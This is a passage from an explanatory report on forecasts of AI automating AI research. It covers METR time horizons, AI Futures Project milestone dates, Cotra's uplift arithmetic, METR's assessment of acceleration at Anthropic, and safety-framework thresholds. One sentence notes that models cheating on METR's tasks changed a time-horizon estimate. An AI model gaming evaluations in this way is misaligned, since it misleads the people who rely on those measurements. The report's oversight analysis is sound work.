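The choice between a steeper line and a bending curve makes little difference to a forecast over six months but a large difference over three years. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches the working month in the table after 11 months, instead of 12 on the straight line. That difference is too small to detect in noisy data. The horizon reaches the working year after 19 months instead of 25. All the later doublings together would fit within 36 months, so the horizon would exceed any given length within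 three years.

Epoch AI warns that these three measures draw heavily on programming and mathematics. Forecasts that extend them to other work assume that AI progress on that work will speed up too, which the data do not show.

### From a coding horizon to an automated coder

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group's later AI Futures Model models this kind of progression quantitatively. Its key milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

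The original version of the model used METR's horizons to estimate how much "effective compute" an Automated Coder needs. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The forecaster picked the horizon an Automated Coder would have, worked out how much effective compute would produce it, and estimated when a company would have that much.

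AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lowered the required horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. Even a year is far longer than most software tasks. Such a high requirement is one way to allow for the gap between tests and work, since a system that completes year-long tasks in a tidy test may manage much less in a company's own code. But nobody has measured how large the allowance should be. The update also adopted a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, at which the lower requirement brings the date forward by six or seven months without any new result from an AI system. Together with other changes, this reduction moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

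In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that the method has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and forecasters disagree strongly about how much the trend bends upwards.

They now prefer to start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were that the uplift was 2, that the uplift minus 1 would double every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

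This approach makes the target easier to define but the starting point harder to measure. METR's follow-up trial, which has a known bias against finding a benefit, gave speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, while an Anthropic staff survey from April 2026 gave an average of 4. Starting from 1.04 moves the forecast date to spring 2030, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027. The 1.04 figure is almost certainly too low for the best tools of August 2026. The figure of 4 comes from people estimating their own speed, which the developers in METR's first trial did badly. Lifland and colleagues reply that a constant bias would not affect the growth rate much, and the surveys show uplift minus 1 growing quickly.

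The three forecasters gave median dates of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland's 10th to 90th percentile range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### How much faster coding speeds up AI progress

An Automated Coder matters to these forecasts because it would help build its successor. This effect is limited because AI research needs more than labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much researchers' work would have to speed up for the rate of progress to double.

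Suppose that larger training runs and better algorithms each normally account for half of a year's progress. Faster researchers don't speed up the construction of data centres, so if total progress is to double, all the extra must come from algorithms. Their annual contribution would have to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5 years' worth of normal progress. If algorithms normally account for two thirds of progress, their contribution would have to rise by a factor of 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to cover uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

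Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Doubling the pace of progress then requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times. Faster research also uses up easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. This brings Cotra's rough estimate of the required uplift to tenfold, close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report.

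Under the same assumptions, a moderate speed-up in research adds little to total progress. If every researcher works twice as fast, algorithmic progress rises by a factor of 1.4 and total progress by only about 20%. This result depends heavily on the assumption that algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, for which there is no strong evidence. If the exponent were two thirds instead of one half, tripling algorithmic progress would take about five times the labour instead of nine times.

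When AI helps improve AI, progress keeps accelerating only if better AI speeds up research more than harder discoveries slow it down. Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which each gain in capability speeds up the next, reaches superintelligence within a year.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Until late 2026, forecasters had to guess how far this feedback had gone. METR staff spent eleven weeks from August to October examining Anthropic's data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

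That earlier period began around the time of the acceleration Epoch AI had found in 2024, so the comparison is with a pace that was already fast. But the estimate is sensitive to how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

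Readers can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The cause of the acceleration is even less certain than its size. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay on an earlier jump in scores, describes a fluke or a much larger model as more plausible than a feedback loop. The distinction matters for forecasting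 because a larger model brings future gains forward once, while a feedback loop would keep adding to them.

METR's public time horizons showed no clear new acceleration in 2026, which seems to conflict with the result from inside Anthropic. Unreleased models may explain part of the difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

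### The November 2026 forecasts

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new dates for AI milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They attribute a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI; the added 0.7 is about 80% of METR's extra 0.9. They now focus on the superhuman AI researcher, a milestone beyond the Automated Coder. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human ones without AI. All the forecasters expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

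The table shows when each of their methods puts the superhuman AI researcher. "Research taste" means skill at choosing which experiments to run.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulated histories with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
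| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods use METR's assessment or Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If staff overestimate their uplift, or if the true acceleration is nearer 1.3, several of the dates move later together. The forecasters describe METR's assessment as the biggest influence on their new dates, so much of the case for 2027 depends on evidence the public cannot examine. They also published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the broad conclusion.

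### How earlier forecasts turned out

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best model at the end of the year would have a 24-hour time horizon, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. By early March this looked far too low. Of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once, and Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours.

METR's November estimate of about a working week (40 hours) lies between Cotra's two forecasts, at the top of the original range. Reaching 100 hours would take another 1.3 doublings, or almost five months at the current rate, so the revised forecast will probably prove too high unless a much stronger model appears in December. The comparison also depends on how METR counts cheating, which changed GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate enough to make either forecast look right or wrong.

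*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted progress that was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, a gain expected within a year would take about 18 months. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. The two were grading their own work, and their result depended on how they combined the predictions. Averaging the pace across individual predictions gave 75%. With more data, they put the pace at about 75% in July 2026, and the August update gave 70% to 90%.

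The November estimate makes this record harder to interpret. AI's contribution to the speed of research now appears to be five months ahead of the scenario, although benchmark progress had been behind it. If both findings are right, the scenario assumed that test scores would rise faster than they did and that a given score would help researchers less than it does. The AI Futures Model had the same problem. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. Either forecasters misjudged how test scores translate into research speed, or METR's estimate is too high, and only further data from inside the companies can show which.

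### What success on checkable tasks implies

Forecasters disagree about dates partly because they interpret the same results differently. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) explains why the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2024, models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

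Patel accepts that this progress favours the parts of mathematics that are easiest to check. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that there is very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient or the model smarter. Working through thousands of well-defined ideas would therefore be worth much more to the company than to mathematicians. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Several of its ingredients were known before its publication in 2017, and one AI researcher thinks someone could have combined them two years earlier.

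Proofs are easier to check than training methods, which weakens the analogy between formal verification and AI research. A failed proof attempt uses some computing time, and a checker can reject it almost immediately. Testing a training method can require a large experiment, and an improvement in a small model may not carry over to a big one. This is why computing power for experiments limits progress in Cotra's calculation. Well-defined tasks also don't measure how well models choose what to test, and models did badly at a choice of that kind in METR's evaluation-design task.

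*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses a reader who uses AI at work every day and objects that the predicted gains haven't appeared. Patel agrees that current models can't automate all white-collar work, partly because they lack basic abilities to learn. But the 2030 forecast requires only that these models, or their near successors, be good enough at AI research to produce better ones, not that today's models be good employees.

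*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a discussion in which Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, yet Erdil also expects that during 2027 AI systems will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Winning a game is about as easy to check as any task, so Erdil evidently does not think that success at such tasks means AI will soon be able to do the rest of human work.

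The dates are closer than they look because they refer to different milestones. Patel's 2030 date is for expert-level ability, while full automation also requires AI to take over the work, some of which is physical. The forecasters disagree mainly about the next two or three years, but Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between 20% and something over 50% hardly changes how urgently society should prepare.

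### Coding evaluations in safety frameworks

AI companies also use these measures to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The company drew on internal research evaluations, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of staff who used the model.

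In an outside review, METR (2026) accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's report but found its evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also neglected the possibility that AI might speed up research dramatically long before it could do all of it. METR accepted the conclusion partly because its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the research work in key fields.

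Coding and research tests are most useful to a safety framework when models fail them. A model that cannot complete a week-long engineering task is very unlikely to be able to replace a research team, but completing the task doesn't show that it can. As models begin to pass nearly every test, a company loses its best grounds for ruling out the danger and has to look directly for signs that AI progress is accelerating.

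Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models, has included such a test since July 2026. As Cotra describes the threshold, overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly be due to AI and not to more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks the company has already crossed it.

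In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version of that report was less definite. It gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The best public estimate of the speedup has a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so a rule that depends on whether the speedup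 is 1.97 or 2 leaves the decision to the judgement of whoever applies it.
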